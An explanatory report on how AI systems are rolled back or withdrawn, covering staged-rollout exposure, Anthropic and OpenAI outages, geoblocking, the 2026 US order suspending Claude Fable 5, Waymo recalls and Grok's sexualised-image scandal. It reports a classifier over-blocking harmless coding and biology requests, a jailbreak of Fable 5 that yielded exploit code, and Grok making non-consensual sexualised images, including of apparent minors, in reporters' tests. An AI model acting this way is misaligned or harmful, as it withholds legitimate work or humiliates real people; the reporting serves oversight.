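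Researchers are also trying to make pre-release tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release, then compares the forecasts with what happened. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It excludes business customers and people who did not let OpenAI use their data, so this method could still miss a fault that mainly affected those groups.

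### How much exposure a small trial saves

A small trial can be compared with a faster rollback by measuring exposure, which is the area under the curve of the share of users on the faulty version over time. Exposure in the GPT-4o case can be estimated with a simplified model in which that share rises steadily from zero to 100% over one day, stays there for three days and falls steadily to zero over another day. The share averages one half during both the rise and the fall, so the total exposure is 0.5 + 3 + 0.5 = 4 days, the same as if every user had been on the faulty version for four days.

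| Scenario | Calculation | Days of full exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Full release, as above | 0.5 + 3 + 0.5 | 4 |
| Full release with an instant rollback | 0.5 + 3 | 3.5 |
| Full release, with the fault recognised a day sooner | 0.5 + 2 + 0.5 | 3 |
| Trial on 5% of users, stopped after three days | 0.05 × 3 | 0.15 |
| Trial on 5% that misses the fault, then full release | 0.15 + 4 | 4.15 |

Stopping the rollout at 5% of users reduces exposure about 27-fold, far more than even an instant rollback would. However, 5% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time would still have been 25 million people. If a quick change to the system prompt halved the harm from the middle of the third full day onwards, it would reduce exposure by only half a day.

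The gain depends on whether the company recognises the fault during the trial. If the probability of recognising it is *p*, expected exposure is 0.15*p* + 4.15(1 − *p*), or 4.15 − 4*p*. With an even chance, that is 2.15 days. With no chance, the trial slightly increases exposure, because it adds three days at 5% to an unchanged full release. OpenAI's A/B test was close to the last case. It may also have raised the chance of a bad release, because users' approval helped HH beat the other candidates.

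Rare harms are hard to catch even with the right measure. Suppose Kestrel handles 20,000 conversations a day and the new model tells a patient to stop taking medicine in one conversation out of 2,000. In three days, a 5% trial would cover 3,000 conversations. On average, 1.5 of them would be dangerous, and there would be a 22% chance that none were. Staff who looked only at average user ratings would almost certainly miss one or two bad answers. A filter that picked out every answer about stopping medicine for a person to read would work much better. The trial would also have to include Irish users, because a group of only New Zealanders would never see a faulty Irish leaflet.

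### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In August 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers and software made Claude's answers worse, even though the company was already testing changes on small canary groups. The routing fault described earlier began on 5 August. A second fault, introduced on 25 August, sometimes made a model output very unlikely characters, so a user writing in English might see a Thai word in the middle of an answer. The third, which began on 25 or 26 August, could make a model fail to select the most probable next word.

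Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late in the month. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine change sent more traffic to the wrong servers, but staff did not immediately connect the two. Anthropic's tests had missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

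Anthropic released a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. The fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Google's Vertex AI by 16 September, and Amazon Bedrock by 18 September. Misrouted requests for the model peaked at only 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, listed the fault as resolved on 9 September, before the rollout was complete, so customers cannot assume that a fault marked "resolved" in such a log has been fixed on every platform.

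Anthropic reversed the other two faults model by model. According to a company notice quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August, before Anthropic rolled back the software responsible. The rollback for Opus 4 was still under way at the time of the notice. The Opus 4.1 dates match those of the character fault, which continued to affect Sonnet 4 until 2 September. For the third fault, Anthropic rolled back Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September, the latter after users reported problems with it too. It also rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault there.

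The routing fault lasted much longer than the GPT-4o update but may have caused less exposure. If it affected 0.8% of requests for the first 24 days and at most 16% for the next six, the total affected by 4 September was less than 1.2 days' worth of requests. This is a rough upper limit for those 30 days, and it understates how many people the fault reached because it is based on requests rather than users.

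### Why some faults last minutes and others weeks

Developers reverse a change fastest when it makes requests fail outright. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change that the company rolled back within an hour. Users of GPT-4.1 mini had problems for about 20 minutes, and users of ChatGPT's search for about 35. In June 2026, a settings change overloaded a shared system, causing slow answers and failed logins. OpenAI switched off the new setting and redirected traffic, and service returned to normal after about two and a quarter hours (OpenAI, 2026).

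Changes in what a model writes are harder to notice, but automatic monitoring can help. In June 2025, OpenAI deployed a version of o4-mini that was meant only to change the length of answers, and rolled it back less than a week later because its monitoring tools had flagged more content than before, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally lowered the longer of GPT-5.2's thinking-time settings, a less conspicuous mistake that it did not reverse until 4 February.

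| Fault | How it showed itself | Time from introduction to reversal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI code change, July 2025 | Failed requests | Under an hour |
| OpenAI settings change, June 2026 | Errors, delays and failed logins | About 2¼ hours |
| Claude Code length instruction, April 2026 | Lower score on a broader set of tests | 4 days |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Complaints and internal signals | About 5 days, including the rollback |
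| o4-mini version, June 2025 | More automatic content flags | Under a week |
| Claude Code memory fault, March 2026 | Forgetful, repetitive answers | 15 days |
| GPT-5.2 thinking time, January 2026 | Less reasoning than users had selected | 25 days |
| Claude routing fault, August 2025 | Complaints about quality | 30 days to the first fix, up to 44 to the last platform |
| Claude Code reasoning default, March 2026 | Complaints about quality | 34 days |

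Companies chose to publish these cases, so they may not be typical. They also don't all suggest that detection is the main source of delay. In spring 2026, users complained soon after Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting, and the company knew exactly what it had changed. It first tried notices and a clearer menu so that people could raise the setting themselves, but most stayed with the default. Anthropic had made the change to shorten long waits, and it decided this was the wrong trade-off only after more complaints.

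The memory fault in Claude Code was hard to detect because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions that staff tested. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Engineers identified the harmful instruction about shorter answers only when they removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic has since promised to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable, with "soak periods" in which it watches the change before going further.

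Sometimes engineers find no single change to reverse. In the autumn of 2025, users of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, complained that it was getting worse, although neither the staff's own use nor the main product statistics showed an immediate problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that let engineers turn individual changes on or off. These flags make it easier to release changes in stages, but each one added makes it harder to tell which combination of changes a user had. The team found slightly weaker performance on some older hardware and a bug, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions, that could make the model switch languages mid-answer. It removed the hardware and prepared a fix for the bug, but found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, so it had no one earlier version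 to restore.

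## How is a system withdrawn from one place or one group of users?

When a company has no sound earlier version to restore, or when only one country's authorities object, it can leave the system as it is and stop serving some of its users. Its servers then have to check whether each request comes from someone in the excluded group. Kestrel's company, for example, has to infer whether a user is in Ireland from a network address, a bank card or a sign-up form.

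### Signals of place and identity

Services commonly use five signals to determine where a user is. The table shows how each would go wrong if Kestrel's company wanted to block everyone who is now in Ireland and nobody else.

| Signal | What it shows | Who would keep access by mistake | Who would lose access by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection joins the public internet | An office worker in Cork whose employer sends all traffic through London | An Irish tourist in Auckland using roaming data |
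| Account country | The country the user chose at sign-up, sometimes backed by a phone number | A New Zealander on holiday in Galway | An emigrant who never updated her account |
| Payment details | The country of the bank that issued the card | Anyone on the free version | An emigrant who kept her Irish card |
| App store | The country of the user's store account | Anyone who already has the app or uses the website | A traveller with an Irish store account |
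| Identity check | The name, and sometimes the nationality, on an official document | A French citizen living in Dublin | An Irish citizen living in Wellington |

Companies usually start by checking the network address, because this requires nothing from the user. Commercial databases match ranges of addresses to countries, so a server can check a request before the model processes it, even if the user has no account. The result depends on the route the traffic takes. A tourist in Auckland with an Irish phone plan appears to be in New Zealand on hotel wifi, but may appear to be in Ireland on roaming data, because mobile operators often route roaming traffic through their home network first. A virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through a server elsewhere, lets people change their apparent location on purpose.

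The IP address is least useful when a business has connected its own software to the model, because the request then comes from the business's server. Suppose a Spanish pharmacy chain has built Kestrel into its website and runs it on servers in Dublin. A block on Irish addresses would cut off the chain's customers in Seville, while an Irish pharmacy with servers in Frankfurt would keep the service.

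A company can combine signals, but it needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose the network address and the account country each miss 10% of the people in Ireland, and that the two errors are independent. If the company blocks a user when either signal points to Ireland, it misses 1% of them. If it blocks only when both do, it misses 19%. Blocking on either signal also shuts out more people who are not in Ireland, which may be acceptable for dangerous medical advice but may not be for a dispute over data protection. In practice, the errors tend to overlap. For example, a New Zealander in Galway who uses her employer's network in Auckland would get past both checks.

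An identity check is harder to fool, but it mostly establishes who someone is. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check for a few uses of its service, in which a user shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The company accepts passports and driving licences, though the latter are generally poor evidence of citizenship. Anthropic may still ban someone who has completed the check if they created their account from an unsupported location.

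### Who applies the block

The company that runs the servers has the most precise control. It can block a whole country, or only health questions from free users in that country. The developer of Kestrel's underlying model, however, receives requests from Kestrel's servers and may not be able to tell which ones came from users in Ireland. It might have to cut off Kestrel altogether or ask Kestrel's owner to apply the block.

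Removing an app from a country's app stores can stop new installations there, but it has little effect on people who already have the app. In February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korea's app stores while the country's privacy regulator examined how the company handled personal data. People who had already installed the app could still use it, and the website stayed open.

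A government can also order internet providers to block a service. They may refuse to look up the site's name, so that a browser cannot find it, or drop traffic sent to its network addresses. Unlike a developer's geoblock, this kind of network block doesn't need the developer's cooperation, so it is useful against a foreign company that ignores the state's orders. It is also cruder. Encryption normally hides a user's questions from the internet provider, so the provider cannot block only Kestrel's health answers. If several websites share an address, blocking it can take down all of them. And a block on the model developer's website would not affect Kestrel, because Irish users connect to Kestrel's servers, and those servers contact the model from wherever they are.

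OpenAI's 2023 block on Italy was a geoblock because OpenAI itself refused requests from there, even though a regulator's ban prompted it. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and the state's network filters also block it.

### A US order based on nationality

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off a group that none of these signals identifies well. The company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong protections against its use in cyberattacks, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer protections, to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

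On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The directive covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was technically a licensing rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which is based on a copy of the letter.

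The order covered people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it, even if neither leaves the country. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that this treats access to a model like access to controlled technical knowledge. It was a new use of the law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the industry had relied on the department's earlier advice that remote access to cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

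The government acted to prevent possible misuse, without a known attack having occurred. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, instead links the order to a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards, published on X on 10 June. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk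 (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It suspended both models for all users worldwide, three days after launching them, rather than rolling them back. It objected that the finding did not justify a recall. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### Why Anthropic could not separate the users

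Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A geoblock on every connection from outside the United States would have shut out foreigners abroad, as the order required, while letting Americans at home keep access. But it would also have shut out Americans abroad, and it would have violated the order by continuing to serve foreign nationals in the United States.

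Foreign users were harder to identify when they reached the models through an employer's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that foreign employees and contractors could use the models through programming tools, sales software or automated agents that their employer had connected to Claude. Some of these tools switch to the newest model automatically, so an employee might use Fable 5 without choosing it. Anthropic would know which company held the account, but not necessarily who was using it or their nationality.

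Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so asking everyone for identification would have taken much longer than 90 minutes. Some cases would also have remained unclear, because a foreign passport does not show whether its holder is a permanent resident of the United States, and the export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens.

Reddie notes that switching the models off may also have served a political purpose. A worldwide shutdown made the order's effects more visible than a partial one would have. The technical explanation is convincing for a Friday-evening deadline, but it is less clear that it would hold for a company with several months to prepare. A service can cut off one group alone only if it knows who belongs to it or has time to find out. Anthropic knew its users' accounts and had some evidence of where they were, but the order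 depended on a fact about them that the company had not needed to collect.

That also explains why Mythos 5 went offline, although only a small set of partners had it. Anthropic knew which organisations they were and could have removed any one of them from the list, but it could not be sure that a partner's staff included no foreign nationals.

### How access returned

The first users to regain access belonged to a group that Anthropic could identify. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a letter lifting the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic therefore no longer had to check the nationality of anyone using the model through an approved organisation, only that the organisation was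 on the list.

More than 100 US institutions were to regain access to Mythos, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Anthropic described them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Lutnick wrote that suitable safeguards were in place, but he kept the right to change the list of institutions at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone because no one had drawn up a comparable list of approved users among the public.

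On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which he listed three conditions that Anthropic had accepted: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for deciding when to reimpose them and no right of appeal.

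Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July through its own website, programming tools and developer platform. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer. The approved US organisations already had Mythos 5 back, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

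Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which Anthropic had trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases, but that figure does not show how well it would stop other techniques. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

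The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often, particularly in routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were complaining about restrictions on coding and basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to reduce these errors over the following weeks.

The dispute therefore ended with a limit on capabilities instead of the original limit on users. Requests to Fable 5 now go through the same classifier whether they come from an American or a Canadian, so Anthropic does not need to know the user's nationality. This addressed a concern about one kind of use, but it would not have satisfied a government that wanted to keep the whole model from foreigners. How much harm the suspension prevented is unknown. Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm. Anthropic also found in tests that several weaker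 models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report.

Anthropic still checks who users are before giving them access to its least restricted models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a successor, released in November 2026, that security teams and life scientists have to apply for through verification programmes. If the company later had to withdraw that model from certain organisations, it would at least know which ones had it. An order based on the nationality of their staff could still cause the same trouble as in June, unless the organisations had checked their employees' nationalities themselves.

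### Robotaxis, where the place is physical

A robotaxi company knows where its system is operating because each car must track its own position to drive. The company can therefore close an area without checking a passenger's nationality, bank or phone settings, but it must decide how large that area should be.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars in the state, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise paused driverless service in the rest of the United States. California had no power over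 roads in Texas or Arizona, but Cruise used the same technology there. In November, it recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds after a collision.

Waymo, a larger operator owned by Alphabet, has since applied a narrower limit within a day. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars, with nobody inside, detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove on. According to Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted all 3,791 affected vehicles that same day by changing their maps and adding weather controls to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This was easier for Waymo than it would have been for a manufacturer that had sold the cars to the public, because Waymo owned every car and did not have to ask customers to install anything or bring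 a car to a garage.

Waymo could enforce these limits, but it still had to predict where the danger would be. In May, another Waymo stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company paused service there (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, 2026). It also suspended all rides in Dallas, Austin, Houston and San Antonio but kept operating in other states, according to Fox 4's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas*. Suspending service across whole cities was a reasonable response to local storms, although it also stopped many rides on dry roads.

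Local limits worked less well for a fault that could appear wherever there were roadworks. On 11 and 19 April, Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled planned closures. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that the restriction applied in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes.

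The two sets of incidents differed in detail, but Waymo covered both in one recall of 3,871 vehicles. Its filing attributed the fault to software that might not recognise a construction zone, or might give too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Cars with that software could make the same mistake in any city with freeway construction. After the Bay Area incidents, Waymo stopped freeway rides in all four areas that had them: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Miami. It continued to operate on ordinary streets. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

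After the June update, Waymo's cars had more incidents in construction zones. In November, California barred the company from the state's freeways, and within about a week it had stopped using freeways throughout the United States. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the incidents in closed lanes had caused no known collisions or injuries. On 19 November, Waymo filed one recall for the closed-lane fault and another for the way its cars respond to hand signals from police. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo had finished the update for hand signals but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, so its cars had to stay off freeways nationwide.

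## What happened when Grok's image tools were blocked only in some countries?

Blocking an image tool in one country contains harm less well than keeping robotaxis out of a city, because fake pictures made elsewhere can still humiliate people in that country. People had been using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make women and children in photographs appear undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. In January 2026, the social network X, which xAI owned, restricted Grok's image tools, and one of the restrictions applied only in some countries.

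This case is the closest available test of a regional restriction on a platform that connects users across borders. The effect of the regional restriction is hard to isolate because X introduced several restrictions within a week, three governments blocked Grok at about the same time, and none of the main image counts is broken down by country.

The restrictions differed between Grok's parts, though press accounts often treat it as one product. The Grok account on X replies in public when a user mentions it in a post. "Grok in X" is the chatbot inside X's app and website. Grok also has a standalone app and website, where users can keep their pictures private.

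### How many images Grok made

Requests to the Grok account surged after 31 December 2025, when Musk posted a picture it had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, estimates that the account made more than 4.4 million images in nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts behind a separate estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), a report for the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, covers the last week of December.

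| Estimate | Period of the sample | Sample and method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 images; one AI model looked for women and another for sexual content; journalists checked a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Random sample of 20,000; AI-assisted classification | 12,995 (65%) were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million of an estimated 4.6 million |
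| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 images; an AI model classified them, with 100 checked by hand | 53% showed people in minimal attire, 81% of them women |

The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Conger and colleagues counted only women and chose a cautious figure. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, as well as people in sexual positions. Because most of Bouchaud's sample predates Musk's post, it suggests that images of people in very little clothing already made up about half of the account's output before the surge. Fortune (2026) reports a higher share, 85%, from researcher Genevieve Oh.

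The three hourly rates are reasonably close. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites Bloomberg for an analysis of a single 24-hour period, which found up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The Times total averages about 8,300 an hour, and CCDH's about 11,400.

The figure for children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 likely images of children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the researchers judged every child's age correctly.

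None of these estimates measures consent, because the researchers classified what each picture showed. Bouchaud offers indirect evidence, reporting that 97.5% of users' replies mentioning Grok were to someone else's post. That figure includes ordinary questions to the chatbot as well as image requests, so it doesn't measure how many people had a stranger alter their photograph.

### What X restricted, and for whom

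On 9 January (8 January according to Conger and colleagues), the Grok account began telling free users that they needed a subscription to make or edit images. The standalone app still let people make images without paying, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). X said it wanted to hold people who abused the account accountable, and subscribers are presumably easier to trace. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk and whose photographs users had altered, objected in Fortune that this left victims to report offenders and the police to track them down.

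Late on 14 January, X announced that users anywhere in the world, paying or not, could no longer use the Grok account to edit images of real people into revealing clothing. X also said it would geoblock all users of the Grok account and of Grok in X from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (statement quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X did not name the jurisdictions.

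Editing alters an existing photograph, while generating produces a new picture. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* separates the rules for editing and generating, but some news reports merged them. The Associated Press report by Kurtenbach (2026), *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, begins by saying that Grok will stop editing photos in this way where that is illegal, which makes the worldwide editing rule sound regional.

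| Part of Grok | From 9 January | Announced on 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Grok account on X | Image tools for paying users only | No editing of real people into revealing clothing, for any user in any country; no generating of such images where they are illegal |
| Grok in X | Free users could still edit images through at least one tool on X | No generating of such images where they are illegal, for any user |
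| Standalone app and website | Still open to free users | No restriction in the announcement |

The geoblock was therefore the smaller part of the announcement. Altering someone's photograph through the Grok account had caused most of the outcry, and that was supposed to stop everywhere. The geoblock mattered for newly generated pictures and for Grok in X, which the worldwide rule did not mention.

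The next morning, Associated Press reporters found that free users could still edit images elsewhere on X and in the standalone service. They also used a free account in California to produce pictures of people in bikinis. These results show that the paywall and the worldwide bar left other image tools open. They don't show that the geoblock had failed, because X had not said it covered California.

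The British government welcomed the changes, although its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she would not rest until every platform met its legal duties. The European Commission said it would check whether the changes protected people in the EU.

Rachel Morrogh, who runs the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre, called the restrictions a "smokescreen" in the Law Society Gazette article *X's Grok restrictions 'a smokescreen'* (2026). She argued that users could easily evade a geoblock, and that people in countries without one could presumably still alter images of people in countries where this is illegal. If X enforced its worldwide rule, the second objection would not apply to editing through the Grok account, but it would still apply to the standalone service and to whatever X allowed only in some countries.

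### Blocks by three governments

Indonesia became the first country to block Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed within a day (Trajano 2026, *Grok*). The Malaysian regulator had earlier sent notices to X and xAI demanding stronger safeguards. The companies' replies relied mainly on users to report bad images, which the regulator considered inadequate (Michigan Public 2026). User reports can help remove an image only after someone has made it.

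The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January, after X had announced the worldwide bar on editing. It lifted the block on 21 January after a technical assessment by several agencies, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments*.

Accounts differ on what xAI promised the Philippines. The Sun Malaysia's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk's Grok AI after content changes* describes an agreement to remove deepfake and pornographic features for the local market. Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) quotes the country's cybercrime agency as saying the platform would "no longer use any content manipulation". The difference matters because, if xAI removed the features only in the Philippines, users abroad could still make fake pictures of people there.

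Malaysia ended its restriction on 23 January, two days after officials met representatives of X. According to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), X had confirmed that the required safety measures were in place. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that Indonesia restored access conditionally on 1 February, under what its ministry called strict supervision. X had sent the ministry a letter describing several layers of protection against misuse. Antara News' *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes an official who called the letter a basis for evaluation and "not the end of supervision".

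The blocks lasted about three weeks in Indonesia, twelve days in Malaysia and five in the Philippines. They reportedly led X and xAI to make commitments, but there is no reported measurement of how much they reduced the number of images people made or saw. It is also unclear how much the blocks influenced X, which was under pressure from Britain, the EU, India and California as well. The governments blocked Grok but not the rest of X, so people in Jakarta could presumably still see pictures that users elsewhere had posted on X.

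Trajano saw the blocks as a sign that Southeast Asian governments could act quickly against a specific harm. She also warned that separate national bans could push harmful content onto less regulated services and leave vulnerable people unprotected wherever safeguards were weakest.

### What later tests found

The share of images from the public Grok account that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). X announced the geoblock only at the end of that period, so it is unlikely to explain the fall. AI Forensics suggests that X had introduced other safeguards by then. The paywall had also changed who was using the account.

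By a rough calculation, the combined effect may have been a fall of around 96% in images of people in minimal attire. Paying users made 22% of the account's images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If they kept making images at the same rate, 22 images would remain out of every 100 made before. At most two of those would show someone in minimal attire, compared with about 53 before. Nobody measured this fall directly, and paying users may have made more or fewer images once the controversy began. Conger and colleagues found that after the mid-January announcement, the account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still produced some milder images.

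Other parts of Grok remained much more permissive. Nine Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) on 14–16 January and in 29 of 43 (67%) on 27–28 January. With so few attempts, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the safeguards hadn't changed, so it is weak evidence that they improved.

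In many of the attempts, the reporters had told Grok that the person did not consent or was especially vulnerable. The reporters did not ask for nudity or explicit sex acts. When given the same or nearly identical requests, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused them all, which suggests that a general refusal was technically feasible.

The British results are hard to reconcile with a later statement by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. In October 2026, Ofcom said xAI had restricted the standalone service around the time Ofcom opened its investigation in January, to stop people generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing. But a reporter in London had obtained such images from Grok. The restriction may have started after the test, worked only some of the time, or covered a different part of Grok.

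AI Forensics also analysed 2,000 users' conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content involved nudity or sexual activity. Some of the images were deepfakes of politicians, and others showed people who appeared to be minors. It reported the images of apparent minors to the French authorities. It said that on 20 January people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals.

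Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. Pictures and videos from the standalone service can also end up on X. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a video shared on X in which St. Clair appeared to dance in a bikini. It was made with Grok's standalone image tool, so restricting only the Grok account would not have stopped anyone from making it.

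The limits on generating new images did not remove those already posted. Bouchaud found on 2 January that most of the material was still online. X later promised to delete posts showing child sexual abuse or nonconsensual nudity. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still available, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. If that sample was representative, more than 6,000 such images remained on X a day after the company announced the geoblock.

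### The maker, the victim and the viewers

X's geoblock checks only the location of the person making an image. If it covers Ireland but not New Zealand, it does not protect someone like the student in Galway described earlier, whose classmates saw a fake picture made in Wellington.

The same rule prevents a user in Galway from making a picture of someone in Wellington. The Irish restriction protects some New Zealanders from Irish users but leaves Irish people exposed to users in New Zealand. This would matter less if people made these images only of others in their own country, but none of the published samples shows how often the user and the person pictured were in the same country.

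X could instead have hidden these pictures from viewers in Ireland. The student's classmates would then be less likely to see the picture on X, but her relatives in Auckland could still see it and send it back to Ireland through another service. X could also have tried to protect people according to where they live, but this would be difficult because a photograph usually doesn't show where its subject lives, and someone else may have posted it. Refusing to edit any real person into revealing clothing, as X promised to do for the Grok account, doesn't require knowing anyone's location.

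Grok's connection to X makes the problem worse. AI Forensics notes that the Grok account's images are public by default and one click away from more than 500 million users. With a private image tool, the user has to share an image before anyone else sees it. On X, a woman could find an altered version of her photograph directly under her own post.

### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, it called X's new measures a "welcome development" but continued the investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, which also notes a separate inquiry by Britain's data protection regulator. Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in standalone Grok because of gaps in the Online Safety Act's coverage of chatbots. In February, it announced an audit of X and of Grok on X using accounts and devices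 it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert.

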